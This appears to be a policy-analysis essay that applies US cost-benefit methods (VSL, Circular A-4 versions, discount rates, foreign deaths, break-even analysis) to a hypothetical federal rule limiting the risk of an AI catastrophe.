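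Federal agencies have also become wary of special VSLs. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew its 2024 guidance on estimating its VSL, citing weak evidence, the risk of lawsuits and the appearance of inflating benefits to reach a desired result. Viscusi had criticised the commission's proposal to double the value for children. An AI agency that added a catastrophe premium to its main estimate could also be accused of inflating benefits, but it could instead report the premium separately. A 20 percent premium, about what Viscusi and colleagues found for bladder cancer, would raise the sample rule's yearly benefit to $1.4 billion.

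### Damage to the survivors

Deaths are only part of the loss in a large catastrophe. During the Covid-19 pandemic, reduced activity cost the United States about 4 percent of GDP, according to a January 2025 draft by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. If an AI incident killed 100,000 people and caused a loss of that size for one year, the economic loss would add about $1.2 trillion to the $1.3 trillion for the deaths. The sample rule's yearly benefit would almost double, to about $2.3 billion. The agency can add the two losses without double counting if it includes only economic losses to people who survive.

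In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (2019), the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck put deaths and economic losses into one calculation by expressing a mass loss of life as the drop in everyone's consumption that would reduce welfare equally. An earlier version, *Averting Catastrophes that Kill*, explains that the equivalent drop is large because someone who loses income gives up their least important spending first, while someone who dies loses everything.

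Mapping Ignorance's *Which catastrophes should be averted?* describes an analysis that took the 1918 influenza as a guide and assumed a pandemic that kills 3.5 percent of the population. The analysis treated this as equal to a 17.5 percent drop in consumption. Each percentage point of mortality therefore counts as five points of consumption, a ratio that comes from estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL).

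The next step is to ask what share of its consumption a society would give up, permanently, to remove the threat. In the simplest version of such a model, and for modest losses, the answer is approximately

yearly chance × equivalent drop in consumption ÷ discount rate.

If a pandemic that severe occurred once every 50 years on average and people discounted future welfare at 3 percent, the share would be 0.02 × 17.5 percent ÷ 0.03, or about 12 percent. In Martin and Pindyck's fuller model, avoiding major pandemics is likewise worth 10 percent or more of annual consumption, partly because pandemics bring economic contractions. They also find that the threat of pandemics makes people willing to pay more to avoid economic disasters. An agency that analyses one catastrophe as if no others existed can therefore misjudge the value of preventing it.

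The same formula can check the sample rule. A hundred thousand deaths are 0.029 percent of the population, equivalent to a consumption drop of about 0.15 percent. With American household consumption at roughly $21 trillion a year, lowering the yearly chance of such an incident by 9 in 10,000 is worth about $930 million a year. That is not far from $1.17 billion, so the more elaborate method hardly changes the answer for an incident of this size.

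It doesn't provide independent support for the VSL, though, because the fivefold ratio is based on VSL estimates. The ratio also can't hold for much larger events, since it would imply that 20 percent mortality is as bad as survivors losing all their consumption. The 3.5 percent mortality in Martin and Pindyck's pandemic is well below that level, but extinction is far above it.

### Three estimates for extinction

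In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner gave an early figure for the cost of human extinction, putting it "very conservatively" at $600 trillion. That is $100,000 for each of the six billion people then alive, at a time when American agencies were using VSLs of several million dollars. Posner chose such a low figure partly because VSL studies concern risks of around 1 in 10,000, and people seem to give much less attention to far smaller risks.

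Posner applied the $600 trillion figure to a particle accelerator on Long Island. Some physicists had feared that it might, with extremely low probability, produce matter that would destroy the Earth. If the chance were 1 in 10 million a year, the expected loss would be $60 million a year, enough to matter in deciding whether to run the machine.

Posner's $600 trillion is meant as a minimum, so it is useful when a precaution is worth its cost even at that value. The exact figure is arbitrary, and Posner could have defended $60 trillion or $6 quadrillion about as well. The sample rule costs $750 million a year if spread evenly over 20 years. At Posner's figure, it would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of extinction by 1 in 800,000, before counting any smaller catastrophe. Failing this test wouldn't show that the rule isn't worth its cost, since the true loss could be many times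 larger. The test also counts deaths in every country, which an American agency might not be allowed to do.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) uses the ordinary VSL to estimate what people would pay to protect their own lives. It assumes a VSL of $10 million and a 1 percent chance that AI kills any given person. Multiplying the two gives $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over 20 years, this is $5,000 a year, so Jones suggests that spending 5 percent of GDP annually could be justified.

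That is the value of removing the whole risk, but spending might remove only part of it or none. Jones's model weighs the consumption people give up against the risk that the money removes. At a VSL of $10 million, spending should continue until one more dollar per person lowers each person's chance of dying by only 1 in 10 million. If spending does not reduce the risk, the right amount is zero. In most of the cases Jones considered, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year was justified, even with no value placed on future generations.

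The result varies widely with the assumptions. According to Klement's *Preventing the Terminator scenario*, halving the initial risk in Jones's model gives spending of 8.3 percent of GDP a year. The figure is 5.9 percent if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk instead of half. The effectiveness of safety spending is an assumption in the model, so a reader who doubts that anyone knows how to spend such sums usefully can reasonably reject these figures. The case for spending 1 percent is stronger because it holds under fairly pessimistic assumptions.

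Jones also compared the AI risk with Covid-19, when the United States gave up 4 percent of GDP as it faced a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. The comparison suggests that Americans will accept large losses to avoid death on this scale, but smaller ones than the VSL implies. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 0.3 percent risk is worth $30,000 a person, and 4 percent of GDP was less than a tenth of that per person.

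An agency could not use Jones's result to defend the sample rule as it stands. Jones assumes each person has a 1 in 100 chance of death, while the sample rule's baseline gives each American about a 1 in 170,000 chance over 20 years. At Jones's VSL, removing that risk entirely would be worth only $59 a person, or $20 billion in all. That exceeds the rule's cost of $15 billion but is far less than 1 percent of GDP, which is over $300 billion every year.

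Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley similarly argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023) that government spending on a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and dangerous AI passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, based on the value of the lives of Americans alive today. They suppose that spending $400 billion on the package would lower the chance of an existential catastrophe over a decade by 0.1 percentage points.

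The sum can be reproduced with the sample rule's VSL of $13 million. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points for 340 million people avoids an expected 340,000 American deaths, worth $4.4 trillion, or eleven times the cost. Although the event is extinction, the method is being applied to individual risks of a familiar size, because each person's risk falls by about 1 in 10,000 a year. That is the same size as the risk in the wage example and well within the range that EPA rules usually address.

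The weak point in Shulman and Thornley's argument is the reduction of 0.1 percentage points, which nobody has measured. The package would break even with a reduction of about 0.009 points, so its benefits would still exceed its costs if their figure were ten times too high. They would not if the figure were a hundred times too high, and forecasts of catastrophe differ by more than a factor of a hundred.

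### Lives never lived

These VSL sums exclude people who would have been born later. Livermore argues that adding up the VSL of everyone alive misses part of the harm of extinction, which also prevents all future lives. Wage studies and surveys cannot fill this gap because they can only collect data on people who already exist.

One option is to count future people as if they were alive now. If the American population would otherwise have stayed at its present size for another thousand years, with people living for 80 years, extinction would prevent about 4.3 billion American lives. At $13 million each, those lives would be worth $55 quadrillion, over twelve times the value of all Americans alive today. The total depends almost entirely on how long humanity would otherwise last and how heavily the agency discounts the future, so the choice of VSL matters little.

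Shulman and Thornley think governments should not base policy on calculations of this kind. People who give overwhelming weight to the far future could justify enormous sacrifices by the present generation, which voters would not accept. Shulman and Thornley propose that such people argue in politics for cost-benefit analysis, which already supports far more spending on catastrophes than governments undertake. They would add only what citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future generations. This extra money could, for example, fund shelters to help a few survivors rebuild, which would do little for most people alive today.

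An agency could try to measure that willingness with surveys. The EPA reports that people often say they will pay more when a measure protects others as well as themselves, and it has considered including such preferences. Including them risks overcounting, because someone who cares about other people's welfare should also care about what the rule costs those people. The wording of the questions could also easily skew surveys about distant descendants. According to Klement, valuing future generations in Jones's model raises the justified spending to 29.5 percent of GDP a year, so an agency that included them would need much better evidence than a few survey answers.

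The issue hardly arises for the sample rule. An incident that killed 100,000 Americans would be a national disaster, but more than 99.9 percent of the population would survive, and later generations would still be born.

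## Choosing the version of Circular A-4 and the discount rate

After valuing each death avoided, an agency must still add up deaths in different years and decide whether to count deaths in other countries. Circular A-4 covers both. OMB rewrote it in 2023 and restored the older version in 2025. The sample rule passes at one of the current version's two discount rates and fails at the other, but it would have passed under the 2023 version.

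### From 2003 to 2023 and back

OMB issued the first Circular A-4 on 17 September 2003, after public comment and peer review. It drew on guidance from the Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Clinton administrations, and agencies used it for twenty years. In April 2023 President Biden's OMB published a draft revision, which eight outside experts reviewed. OMB issued the final version on 9 November 2023. From 1 March 2024, agencies had to apply it to proposed rules and to final rules that skip the proposal stage, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025). They had to apply it to all other final rules from 1 January 2025.

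The 2023 version applied to ordinary final rules for six weeks from that second date. Sources disagree about when it ended. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, and Robinson, in *Guidance Is Not Enough*, put the rescission in January 2025, while Febrizio and colleagues and Dudley (2025), in *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis*, put it in February. The dates differ because the rescission took two steps. Section 6(b) of Executive Order 14192, signed on 31 January, instructed the OMB director to revoke the 2023 circular and reinstate the 2003 one. The director did so in a memorandum that OMB lists under 12 February 2025.

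An agency that proposed a rule in 2024 and finalized it after that date had to change methods in between. If the sample rule had followed this schedule, the agency would have reported net benefits of $4.1 billion in the proposal and a net loss of $2.6 billion, at a 7 percent discount rate, in the final version, with no change in the evidence on AI.

OMB made the same reversal in Circular A-94, its guide to the costs and benefits of the government's own spending programmes. *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) revoked the 2023 edition on 8 April 2025 and reinstated the October 1992 edition. A March 2026 memorandum updated the discount rates for A-94, but OMB lists no further change to A-4 up to 24 June 2026. An agency drafting an AI rule would therefore start from the 2003 version of A-4.

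### Whether OMB needed a review first

Critics of the reversal have a legal argument under the Regulatory Right-to-Know Act of 2000. The Act requires OMB to issue guidelines that standardise how agencies measure costs and benefits, and to have independent experts review those guidelines. OMB cited the Act in its April 2023 request for comments on the draft circular. If Circular A-4 is the set of guidelines that the Act requires, OMB should obtain peer review before replacing one version with another. OMB had also invited public comment in 2003 and 2023, but in 2025 only twelve days passed between the president's order and the memorandum.

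OMB's best reply is that the 2003 text had already gone through public comment and peer review, and that the Act does not require a second review when OMB returns to guidelines that passed the first. The Act's provision on public comment covers OMB's report to Congress on the costs and benefits of federal rules, not the guidelines. These points answer the complaint about public comment fairly well but are less convincing on peer review, because experts who read a draft in 2003 could not judge whether its discount rates would still be right two decades later.

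A challenge might fail, because the Act gives nobody an express right to sue and a court could treat the circular as internal guidance that binds no one outside the government. Even if a judge restored the 2023 version, OMB could hold a review and withdraw it again. A developer or campaign group would do better to challenge the analysis of a particular rule.

### What the two versions require

| Subject | 2003 version, now in force | 2023 version, withdrawn |
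|---|---|---|
| Discount rate | 3 and 7 percent, with results at both | 2 percent |
| Effects outside the United States | Reported separately from the main analysis | Allowed in the main analysis in some cases |
| Distributional weights | None; agencies describe who gains and who loses | Optional, alongside an unweighted estimate |
| Risk aversion | Expected value is the central estimate | Agencies may adjust for people's dislike of risk |
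| Unquantified effects | Agencies describe them and judge their importance | Much the same, with a prominent summary table |
| Long time spans | Optional extra estimate at a lower, positive rate | Rate falls in steps from 2.0 to 1.1 percent |

Distributional weights give a dollar more value when it goes to a poorer person. The 2023 text suggested a formula with an elasticity of 1.4, which makes a dollar worth about $2.64 to someone with half the median income and 38 cents to someone with twice the median. If people with twice the median income bore the whole $15 billion cost of the sample rule, the weighted cost would be $5.7 billion. The benefits would need no weights, because a uniform VSL already values rich and poor people's lives equally. The rule would then pass at a 7 percent discount rate.

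Cordes, one of the eight peer reviewers, objected that a weighted figure mixes the question of whether a rule is efficient with whether it is fair. A reader who saw only the $5.7 billion figure could not tell that developers had to spend $15 billion. Dudley added that economists have no scientific basis for comparing what a dollar means to different people. The final text partly addressed the objection by also requiring unweighted estimates and barring agencies from treating the weighted figure as primary if it was less informative.

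The case for the older approach to risk aversion is weaker for catastrophes. Dudley argued that agencies should keep to expected values because good and bad luck average out across the large population a rule affects. That holds for the truck rule, but not for 100,000 deaths that happen together or not at all. A country might reasonably pay more than the expected $1.17 billion a year to eliminate that risk.

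The two texts also treat irreversible outcomes in opposite ways. In the 2003 circular, OMB told agencies to consider more research before acting when uncertainty could change the result, "especially" in cases with "irreversible or large upfront investments". Here the irreversible outcome is the money that a rule makes companies spend. An agency that goes ahead has to explain why waiting would cost more than the new information is worth, counting any harm to the public from the delay. In the April 2023 draft, OMB instead warned that the costs of delay "may be especially high when regulating to protect against irreversible harms". In a footnote, OMB encouraged analysts to consider whether a rule that involved catastrophic risk might impose costs on future generations.

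Both concerns apply to the sample rule. Waiting a year forgoes protection worth $1.17 billion. If the year's research had a 1 in 10 chance of showing that the rule would achieve nothing, the research would save an expected $1.5 billion, and waiting would be worthwhile. At a 1 in 20 chance, waiting would not be worthwhile. In *LawAI's thoughts on proposed updates to U.S. federal benefit-cost analysis*, a comment from the Institute for Law & AI, Winter, Van Ardsale and Frazier (2023) gave the release of a powerful model's weights as an example of a step that may be impossible to undo. They found OMB's guidance on such decisions insufficient and asked for a minimum period over which agencies must look ahead.

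Under a smaller change made in 2023, if Congress had written the 1 in 10,000 limit into a statute, an agency could have treated the limit as part of the baseline and analysed only what the agency added. Dudley preferred the older baseline, which leaves the statute out, because Congress may want to reconsider a law whose costs turn out to be high.

The other change encouraged agencies to explain why they assumed full compliance when evidence suggested that some companies would not comply. Suppose the sample rule achieved only 80 percent of its intended risk reduction. At a 3 percent discount rate, its benefits would fall from $17.4 billion to $13.9 billion, less than its $15 billion cost. But if the companies that ignored the rule also avoided a fifth of the spending, the cost would fall to $12 billion and the rule would still pass. An agency that adjusts either benefits or costs for noncompliance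 therefore has to adjust both.

### Where 3, 7 and 2 percent come from

The 3 percent rate is based on what savers earn for postponing consumption. OMB took the average yield on ten-year Treasury notes over the thirty years before 2003, about 8.1 percent, and subtracted average inflation of about 5 percent. The 7 percent rate is an estimate of the average return on private investment before tax. It is meant for rules that reduce private investment, because the country loses what that investment would have earned. OMB's earliest guidelines used 10 percent, and OMB lowered the rate to 7 percent in 1992.

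For the 2023 draft, OMB repeated the Treasury calculation with newer data and got 1.7 percent, but the final figure was 2.0 percent. OMB also dropped the separate 7 percent rate for displaced investment. Agencies could instead use the "shadow price of capital", converting each dollar of lost investment into the future consumption it would have funded and then discounting everything at the same rate. Cordes called this approach conceptually correct but doubted that agencies could apply it consistently.

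The peer reviewers mostly accepted that 7 percent was too high for a default, but they did not accept 2 percent as the only rate. Graham and Noe report that most of them wanted results at more than one rate, to avoid false precision, and that every past president of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis opposed a single rate. Cordes proposed 3 percent, with 2 percent as the low case and 4 or 5 percent as the high one. Cordes and Dudley pointed out that the Federal Reserve had deliberately held interest rates down for much of the period used to calculate the 2 percent rate, and might not do so again.

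Cordes also argued that the old rates were implausible, because a 7 percent return after tax would correspond to a market interest rate of about 14 percent. But OMB described its 7 percent as a return before tax, so this calculation counts the tax twice. The objection to false precision is stronger. An agency can easily calculate its totals at several rates, and a reader who sees only one total cannot tell whether the conclusion depends on the rate. Graham and Noe expect future administrations to require several rates, though not necessarily 3 and 7 percent.

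### The sample rule at each rate

If the sample rule's yearly benefit of $1.17 billion arrives at the end of each year, the present value of 20 years of benefits is that amount multiplied by (1 − (1 + r)^−20) ÷ r, where r is the discount rate. The multiplier is 14.9 at 3 percent and 10.6 at 7 percent.

| Discount rate | Who uses or proposes it | Benefits | Net benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 percent | 2003 circular | $12.4 billion | −$2.6 billion |
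| 5 percent | Cordes, high case | $14.6 billion | −$0.4 billion |
| 3.5 percent | British government | $16.6 billion | $1.6 billion |
| 3 percent | 2003 circular; Cordes, default | $17.4 billion | $2.4 billion |
| 2 percent | 2023 circular | $19.1 billion | $4.1 billion |
| 0 percent | Winter and colleagues, for irreversible harm | $23.4 billion | $8.4 billion |

The rule breaks even at a discount rate of about 4.7 percent, between the two official rates. An agency would have to report that the rule passes at 3 percent and fails at 7 percent, and then argue which result deserves more weight. That depends partly on where the $15 billion comes from. If developers raised prices, their customers would consume less, which supports using 3 percent. If developers built fewer data centres, investment would fall, and opponents of the rule would argue for 7 percent.

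Analysts can check the opponents' case with the shadow price of capital. If the whole cost displaces investment, and each dollar invested would have produced consumption worth $1.20 today, the effective cost is $18 billion. At a 2 percent discount rate, the rule's benefits still exceed that cost by about $1.1 billion, but at 3 percent they fall short by about $0.6 billion. Displaced investment is therefore a valid objection to the sample rule, but a weaker one than it appears at 7 percent.

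Much of the disagreement disappears if the costs are spread out. A developer's safety work is largely a continuing expense, such as staff, testing and computing time. If the sample rule cost $750 million a year for 20 years instead of $15 billion at once, benefits would exceed costs by $420 million every year, and no discount rate could reverse that result. An agency should find out when the money will be spent before it puts much effort into defending a rate. Dudley wants OMB to insist that agencies publish undiscounted costs and benefits for each year. She criticises the EPA for analysing a major air quality standard using a single year, by which time companies would already have paid for their equipment. If the sample rule's $15 billion were all spent at the start, the same method applied to its tenth year would show $1.17 billion in benefits and no costs.

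Growth in the VSL also offsets some of the discounting. If the VSL rises by 1.117 percent a year, as the health department assumes, a 3 percent discount rate reduces the value of future lives by only about 1.9 percent a year. The sample rule's benefits would then be worth about $19.4 billion at 3 percent and $13.6 billion at 7 percent, so the rule would still fail at the higher rate.

The discount rate matters much less here than it does for climate policy. Moving from 7 to 2 percent raises the sample rule's benefits by about half, but it multiplies the present value of avoiding $1 billion of climate damage a century from now by 120, from $1.2 million to $138 million. If the forecasters are right, AI risk is closer than that, and the rate matters less for nearer harms. If the rule prevented the same 1,800 expected deaths in its first five years instead of over twenty, its benefits would be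 worth $19.2 billion at 7 percent and $22.1 billion at 2 percent, and it would pass at both rates.

### Counting deaths abroad

The sample rule's benefits so far include only American deaths avoided. An engineered pathogen or a failure in widely used software would probably kill people in other countries too. If an incident killed the same share of people everywhere, 100,000 American deaths would come with about 2.3 million deaths abroad. Valuing those deaths at $13 million each would raise the rule's yearly benefit from $1.17 billion to about $28 billion. Over 20 years, at a 7 percent discount rate, that benefit has a present value of roughly $299 billion, about twenty times the rule's cost. Which deaths are counted therefore matters far more than which discount rate is used.

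Under the 2003 circular, an agency's main analysis should focus on citizens and residents of the United States, with effects abroad reported in a separate section. The sample rule would still show a loss at 7 percent in the main table, however many people it protected abroad. In the separate section, the agency could show that counting about 21,000 deaths abroad per incident, valued at the American VSL, would be enough to turn the loss into a gain.

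The 2023 version let agencies include effects on foreigners in the main analysis in some circumstances. Winter and colleagues supported this because pandemics and similar dangers require governments to cooperate, and a country that ignores harm to others can hardly expect other countries to consider harm to it. This argument applies well to AI, since Americans would benefit if other governments held their own developers to a strict limit, and those governments might ask for the same in return.

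Dudley found most of OMB's reasons for considering effects abroad sensible, but objected to a clause that let agencies leave out the domestic figures if these were hard to separate or might mislead. Dudley argued that agencies should not impose net losses on Americans for the benefit of other countries while hiding that fact. The final text kept an exception for effects that an agency could not practically separate. For the sample rule, the separation is easy in principle, since an agency can count deaths by country in each scenario.

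Cordes proposed a compromise in which an agency can count whatever Americans would pay to protect people in other countries. Research suggests that this is less than they would pay to protect one another. If Americans valued a benefit to foreigners at 20 cents on the dollar, the incident with 2.3 million deaths abroad would give the sample rule a yearly benefit of about $6.6 billion and a present value of $70 billion at a 7 percent discount rate, still far above the cost. But the 20 cents is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the true figure for AI catastrophe.

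Counting only domestic costs and benefits can also help a rule pass. American AI companies have foreign shareholders and customers, who would bear part of the cost. If they bore a quarter of the $15 billion, the domestic cost would be $11.25 billion, and the sample rule would pass even at a 7 percent discount rate. An agency that leaves foreign costs out of the main analysis should also leave out foreign benefits, and show both in the separate section.

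### When the effects reach later generations

If an agency counts people who have not been born, the discount rate is the most important number in its analysis of a catastrophe that would end humanity. In the earlier example, the American population would otherwise stay at its present size for a thousand years, with about 4.25 million births a year. At $13 million per life, extinction would cost about $55 trillion for each year of that future, in addition to the $4.4 quadrillion for Americans alive today.

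| Discount rate | Value of the future lives lost |
|---|---|
| 7 percent | $0.8 quadrillion |
| 3 percent | $1.8 quadrillion |
| 2 percent | $2.8 quadrillion |
| 1.1 percent | $5.0 quadrillion |
| 0 percent | $55 quadrillion |

Future generations account for less than a fifth of the loss from extinction at a 7 percent discount rate and more than nine-tenths at zero. If a rule made a one-time cut of 1 in a million in the chance of extinction, future lives would add $0.8 billion to its benefits at 7 percent and $55 billion at zero.

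Under the 2003 circular, an agency whose rule has important effects on later generations may add an estimate at "a lower but positive discount rate", while still reporting results at 3 and 7 percent. Graham and Noe point out that the return to the 2003 text withdrew the authority to use a declining rate but did not prohibit these lower-rate estimates. An agency regulating AI could therefore supplement its main table today with results at 2 percent or 1 percent.

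The 2023 schedule instead lowered the rate for distant effects, from 2.0 percent at first to 1.1 percent more than a century ahead, because future interest rates are uncertain. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1 percent or 5 percent. A payment of $1 billion in 100 years is worth $370 million today at 1 percent and $8 million at 5 percent, for an average of $189 million. The single rate that gives this average is about 1.7 percent, well below the 3 percent midpoint. Over 200 years the equivalent rate falls to about 1.35 percent, because the 5 percent case adds almost nothing to the average.

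Cordes accepted that the literature gave some support to this method, but warned that the schedule depends heavily on assumptions about the possible rates. If they were 2 and 4 percent instead of 1 and 5, the midpoint would still be 3 percent, but the equivalent rate over 100 years would be about 2.6 percent. OMB had offered little justification for its figures. This does not affect the sample rule, because the 2023 schedule stayed at 2.0 percent for well over 20 years.

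Britain includes the chance of catastrophe in its discount rate. The 3.5 percent rate adds 2 percent for expected growth in incomes to 1.5 percent for time preference. Winter and colleagues note that the time preference part covers the risk of an event so devastating that it wipes out the returns from every government project. This makes sense for a road or a hospital, which is worth less if society may not survive to use it. But a successful rule against catastrophe makes such an event less likely, and so should lower the rate. If a rule cut the yearly chance of extinction from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, a rate of 2 percent would become 1.91 percent, and a permanent stream of benefits would be worth nearly 5 percent more, a gain that an agency using a fixed rate would miss.

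### A zero rate for irreversible harm

The Institute for Law & AI wanted OMB to go further and consider a discount rate of zero where harm is irreversible. The usual reason for discounting is that a resource available now can be invested to produce more later. Winter and colleagues argue that this reason fails when a rule determines whether something irreplaceable survives. An extinct species cannot be bought back with the proceeds of an investment, so its value should be the same in every year.

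The sample rule would pass easily at a zero rate, but whether it belongs in the category is less clear. Every death is irreversible, and Winter and colleagues count any rule that changes the probability of an irreversible harm. Their definition would therefore include the truck rule and every other rule that saves lives, although they say their proposal applies to a narrow set of cases. OMB would need a stricter definition, perhaps limited to the loss of a whole species or society.

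Discounting costs at 3 percent while leaving benefits undiscounted creates a harder problem, because postponing the rule then always looks better. Delaying the whole 20-year programme by a year lowers the present cost of the sample rule by $437 million, while the benefits remain $23.4 billion. The same reasoning applies the next year, so the agency never acts. Winter and colleagues acknowledge this objection, which comes from the legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Arden Rowell. The objection no longer holds if the danger has an end date, because a year's delay then gives up $1.17 billion of protection to save $437 million. Forecasters who expect a brief, dangerous period in AI development could make that case, but the sample rule assumes a constant risk, which does not support it.

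Applying a zero discount rate to costs as well removes the incentive to wait, but it ignores what the money could earn if invested. At 3 percent, $15 billion would grow to about $27 billion in 20 years. If safety cost the same then as it does now, that larger sum would protect more people.

The proposal is most persuasive for extinction, since nobody would be left to receive the investment's proceeds. But a zero rate makes the answer depend on how long humanity would otherwise have lasted, which nobody knows. Extending the future from 1,000 years to 10,000 multiplies the $55 quadrillion by ten. At 1.1 percent, the same extension adds almost nothing, because the first few centuries already account for nearly all the value. A low positive rate therefore gives later generations substantial weight without making the analysis depend on a guess about the distant future. The 2003 circular also allows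 a low positive rate but not a zero rate, since the rate must be "lower but positive."

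## Analysing small chances of extreme loss

The sample rule passes at a 3 percent discount rate and fails at 7 percent, but both results depend on knowing the chance of an incident and its death toll, and a real agency would know neither. Analysts' standard tools for uncertain numbers work well when the plausible values are fairly close together, but less well for a small chance of an enormous loss. Some economists and lawyers think such cases call for a different way of deciding.

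### Ranges and sensitivity tests

An analyst usually starts with sensitivity tests, changing one uncertain number at a time and recalculating the result. At 3 percent, where the sample rule's net benefits are $2.4 billion, the tests might look like this.

| Assumption changed | Low value | Net benefits | High value | Net benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline yearly chance | 5 in 10,000 | −$7.3 billion | 20 in 10,000 | $21.7 billion |
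| Deaths per incident | 10,000 | −$13.3 billion | 1 million | $159 billion |
| VSL | $6.6 million | −$6.2 billion | $21.5 million | $13.8 billion |
| Cost | $10 billion | $7.4 billion | $20 billion | −$2.6 billion |

The death toll matters most by far, so the agency would learn more from studying how large an AI incident might be than from refining its VSL. But the table doesn't show how likely each value is, so an incident that kills a million people could be as plausible as one that kills 10,000, or a hundred times less so. Changing one number at a time also leaves out the effect of several changing together. A low baseline and a high cost could easily occur together, for example if developers had already taken the cheap precautions.

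### Full probability analysis

Under the 2003 circular, agencies should estimate how likely different results are for rules with effects above $1 billion a year. In a memorandum, OMB listed this estimate among the significant changes from its earlier guidance. The analyst gives each uncertain input a probability distribution. A computer then draws a value from each distribution, calculates net benefits, and repeats this thousands of times. The agency reports the average result along with the high and low ones.

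The average can be far from the typical case when a distribution has a fat tail, meaning that extreme outcomes are much more likely than under a bell curve. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) gives the example of American share prices, which fell 26 percent in their worst month between 1871 and 2021. Under a bell curve with the same average and spread, the worst monthly fall in 150 years would have been about 15 percent. Pandemics, wars and earthquakes also have fat tails.

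Suppose that 90 percent of AI incidents would kill 10,000 Americans, 9 percent would kill 100,000 and 1 percent would kill 10 million. The average is 118,000 deaths, and the rarest kind of incident accounts for 85 percent of it. An agency that analysed only the most likely incident would report a net loss of $13.3 billion at a 3 percent discount rate. If it used the average instead, it would report a net gain of $5.5 billion. That gain would become a loss of $3.2 billion if only half a percent of incidents were of the worst kind and the mildest kind made up the difference. The agency could not determine from any data whether the right figure is 1 percent or half a percent.

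Forecasters also disagree about the baseline. Suppose the agency gives 70 percent weight to the view that existing efforts already hold the yearly chance to 1 in 10,000, and 30 percent to the view that it is 1 in 250. On average the rule would then lower the chance by 11.7 in 10,000, and it would pass even at a 7 percent discount rate, with net benefits of $1.1 billion. But the agency would also see a 70 percent chance that the $15 billion would achieve nothing. A full probability analysis would show this, while a single expected value would not. The analysis would also give the rule's opponents an argument from the Benzene case, in which OSHA had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not.

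When disagreement is too deep to support any defensible probability distribution, the circular allows the agency to describe the results under several plausible scenarios and set out the evidence for each. Disagreement over forecasts of AI catastrophe is probably that deep, but scenarios without weights leave the reader with the same difficulty as the sensitivity table.

### Break-even analysis

In break-even analysis, the agency solves for the unknown number instead of estimating it. At 3 percent, 20 years of protection against a yearly $1.3 trillion loss is worth 14.9 times $1.3 trillion, multiplied by the cut in the yearly chance. To match the $15 billion cost, the cut must be about 7.8 in 10,000. The sample rule is supposed to achieve 9 in 10,000, so it passes by a small margin.

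At 7 percent, the required cut is 10.9 in 10,000, which is more than the whole baseline risk of 10 in 10,000. Even a rule that removed the danger completely would fail, because its benefits would be worth only $13.8 billion.

The agency can solve for any of its assumptions in the same way, keeping the others as they are.

| Assumption | Value assumed | Break-even at 3 percent | Break-even at 7 percent |
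|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in the yearly chance | 9 in 10,000 | 7.8 in 10,000 | 10.9 in 10,000 |
| Baseline, with the limit at 1 in 10,000 | 10 in 10,000 | 8.8 in 10,000 | 11.9 in 10,000 |
| Deaths per incident | 100,000 | 86,000 | 121,000 |
| VSL | $13 million | $11.2 million | $15.7 million |

The baseline and the death toll in the right-hand column are well within the range that forecasters have suggested. An opponent who relies on the 7 percent result therefore has to believe that 100,000 deaths is about right and 121,000 is too many, even though 100,000 is only a round number.

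*The Limits of Quantification* (Sunstein, 2014) gives the fullest defence of break-even analysis. Sunstein headed OIRA from 2009 to 2012 and often dealt with rules whose main benefits had no dollar value. The Transportation Department issued a rule of this kind in 2014, requiring rear-view cameras in new cars at a cost of $546 million to $620 million, against quantified benefits of $265 million to $396 million. It justified the difference partly by the anguish of parents who reverse over their own children. Break-even analysis lets people debate whether sparing families that anguish, along with the other unquantified benefits, is worth at least $200 million or so.

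Sunstein wants agencies to look for upper and lower bounds on the unknown quantity, and for comparable cases that already have a value, so that they don't just name a convenient threshold and declare it met. Bounds would not settle the sample rule, because the forecasts of AI risk, converted to yearly rates, run from 0.5 to 470 in 10,000 for outcomes of various kinds, and the break-even point lies within that range. If bounds and comparisons both fail, the agency should say what information is missing and under what conditions the benefits would justify the costs. Sunstein calls this "conditional justification". For the sample rule, the agency would say roughly that, at 3 percent, the rule is worth its cost if current practice leaves a yearly chance of at least 8.8 in 10,000 and compliance would bring that down to 1 in 10,000.

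In rare cases even this gives no guidance, and Sunstein accepts that regulators may simply have to pick. *Financial Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis* extends the defence to rules against financial crises. The legal scholar John Coates had argued that regulators know too little to estimate the benefits of such rules at all.

### How Homeland Security used it

An AI regulator would face the same difficulty that the Department of Homeland Security has long faced. *Homeland Security*, the Belfer Center's summary of a talk by the consultant Jennifer Baxter, lists the obstacles: it is hard to estimate how much a security measure reduces risk, no market shows what people would pay for that reduction, and much of the evidence is classified.

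One of the department's agencies, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), began putting body scanners in airports in 2008. A court ordered it in 2011 to take public comment on them. Its 2013 proposal did not estimate how much the scanners reduced the chance of an attack, and reviewers at the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, complained that it lacked even a break-even analysis. The agency added one to the final rule, *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (TSA, 2016). The scanners cost about $205 million a year. For the benefits to equal that cost, they had to prevent one attack every 5.25 years if the target was a small aircraft, or one every 23.5 years if it was a large one.

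Those figures imply a direct loss of roughly $1.1 billion to $4.8 billion per attack. As GAO's *Department of Homeland Security, Transportation Security Administration* (2016) noted, they leave out indirect costs and damage to the wider economy, so the true threshold was probably lower. The timing was less defensible, because the scanners had cost $1.44 billion by the end of 2014, two-thirds of the ten-year total, before the public saw any break-even figure.

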